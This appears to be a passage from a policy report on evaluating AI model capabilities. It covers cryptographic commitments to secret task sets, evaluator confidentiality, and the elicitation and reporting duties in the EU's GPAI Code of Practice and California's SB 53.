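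Developers take some risk by giving evaluators this access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can infer details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, which other industries already use.

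Evaluators can also prove that they have not changed a secret task set, using a cryptographic commitment. The evaluator puts the tasks T and a random number r through a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the result:

c = H(r, T)

An evaluator can commit to its tasks T by publishing c, a cryptographic hash of T and a random string r. Nobody can work out the tasks from c, and in practice the evaluator cannot find different tasks that give the same c. Later it shows T and r to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the result matches c, the evaluator had exactly those tasks on the day it published c. It could commit to its prompts or scaffold in the same way before a test.

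Committing to each task separately lets the auditor inspect a few without seeing the rest. Suppose 40 of 400 practice networks have a scoring fault. An auditor who opens 20 at random has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them, and 95% of the set stays secret. The commitment doesn't show that the tasks measure the right thing or that the evaluator reported every run. An evaluator could also commit to several task sets and reveal only the most convenient one, unless somebody keeps a public count of its commitments.

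More ambitious tools would let evaluators run secret tasks on a secret model. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can run a test without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must handle large calculations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them widely. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

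Some evaluators rely on trusted reviewers and use no cryptography. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models withstand attempts to get past their safeguards. It published the results, withheld the prompts and code, and kept the evidence for authorised auditors to examine.

### The duties in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out the most detailed duties on elicitation. It is one chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and applies to models that pose risks to society as a whole. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the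 Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, developers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk of underestimating the model. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse it, which amounts to a legal version of human-bounding elicitation. Their elicitation must also match how they expect customers to use the model, for example by giving it an equivalent scaffold or tools.

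The appendix doesn't specify how capable these misusers are. Developers take that from their own risk scenarios, so a developer that assumes an unskilled attacker has an easier test to pass. The Code is more specific about people who might steal a model. Its definition of non-state outside attackers includes a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer that assumed a similar group of misusers would need far more elicitation work than STREAM's six researchers could do in eight weeks.

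Before or soon after releasing a model, a developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, a report describing how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires. The developer may also have to update the report if the state of the art in evaluation materially improves, so it could have to reconsider an old result because of another group's new elicitation method.

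The public gets much less, because developers must publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code doesn't require it to describe the elicitation. Some developers voluntarily report more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2 and found elicitation details in their reports, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons-related tests.

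The Code also protects outside evaluators' know-how. Developers must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they cannot find anyone qualified. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission, which helps keep private tasks out of the next model's training data. Evaluators must agree to protect the developer's confidential information, but they keep control over publishing their findings.

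California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they assess and control risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has complied.

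The AI Office sees enough to ask better questions than the public can, but a description of the elicitation isn't enough to judge how strong it was. The office's staff would also need to know what a stronger attempt looks like, and most people who know that work for the developers and a few evaluation groups.
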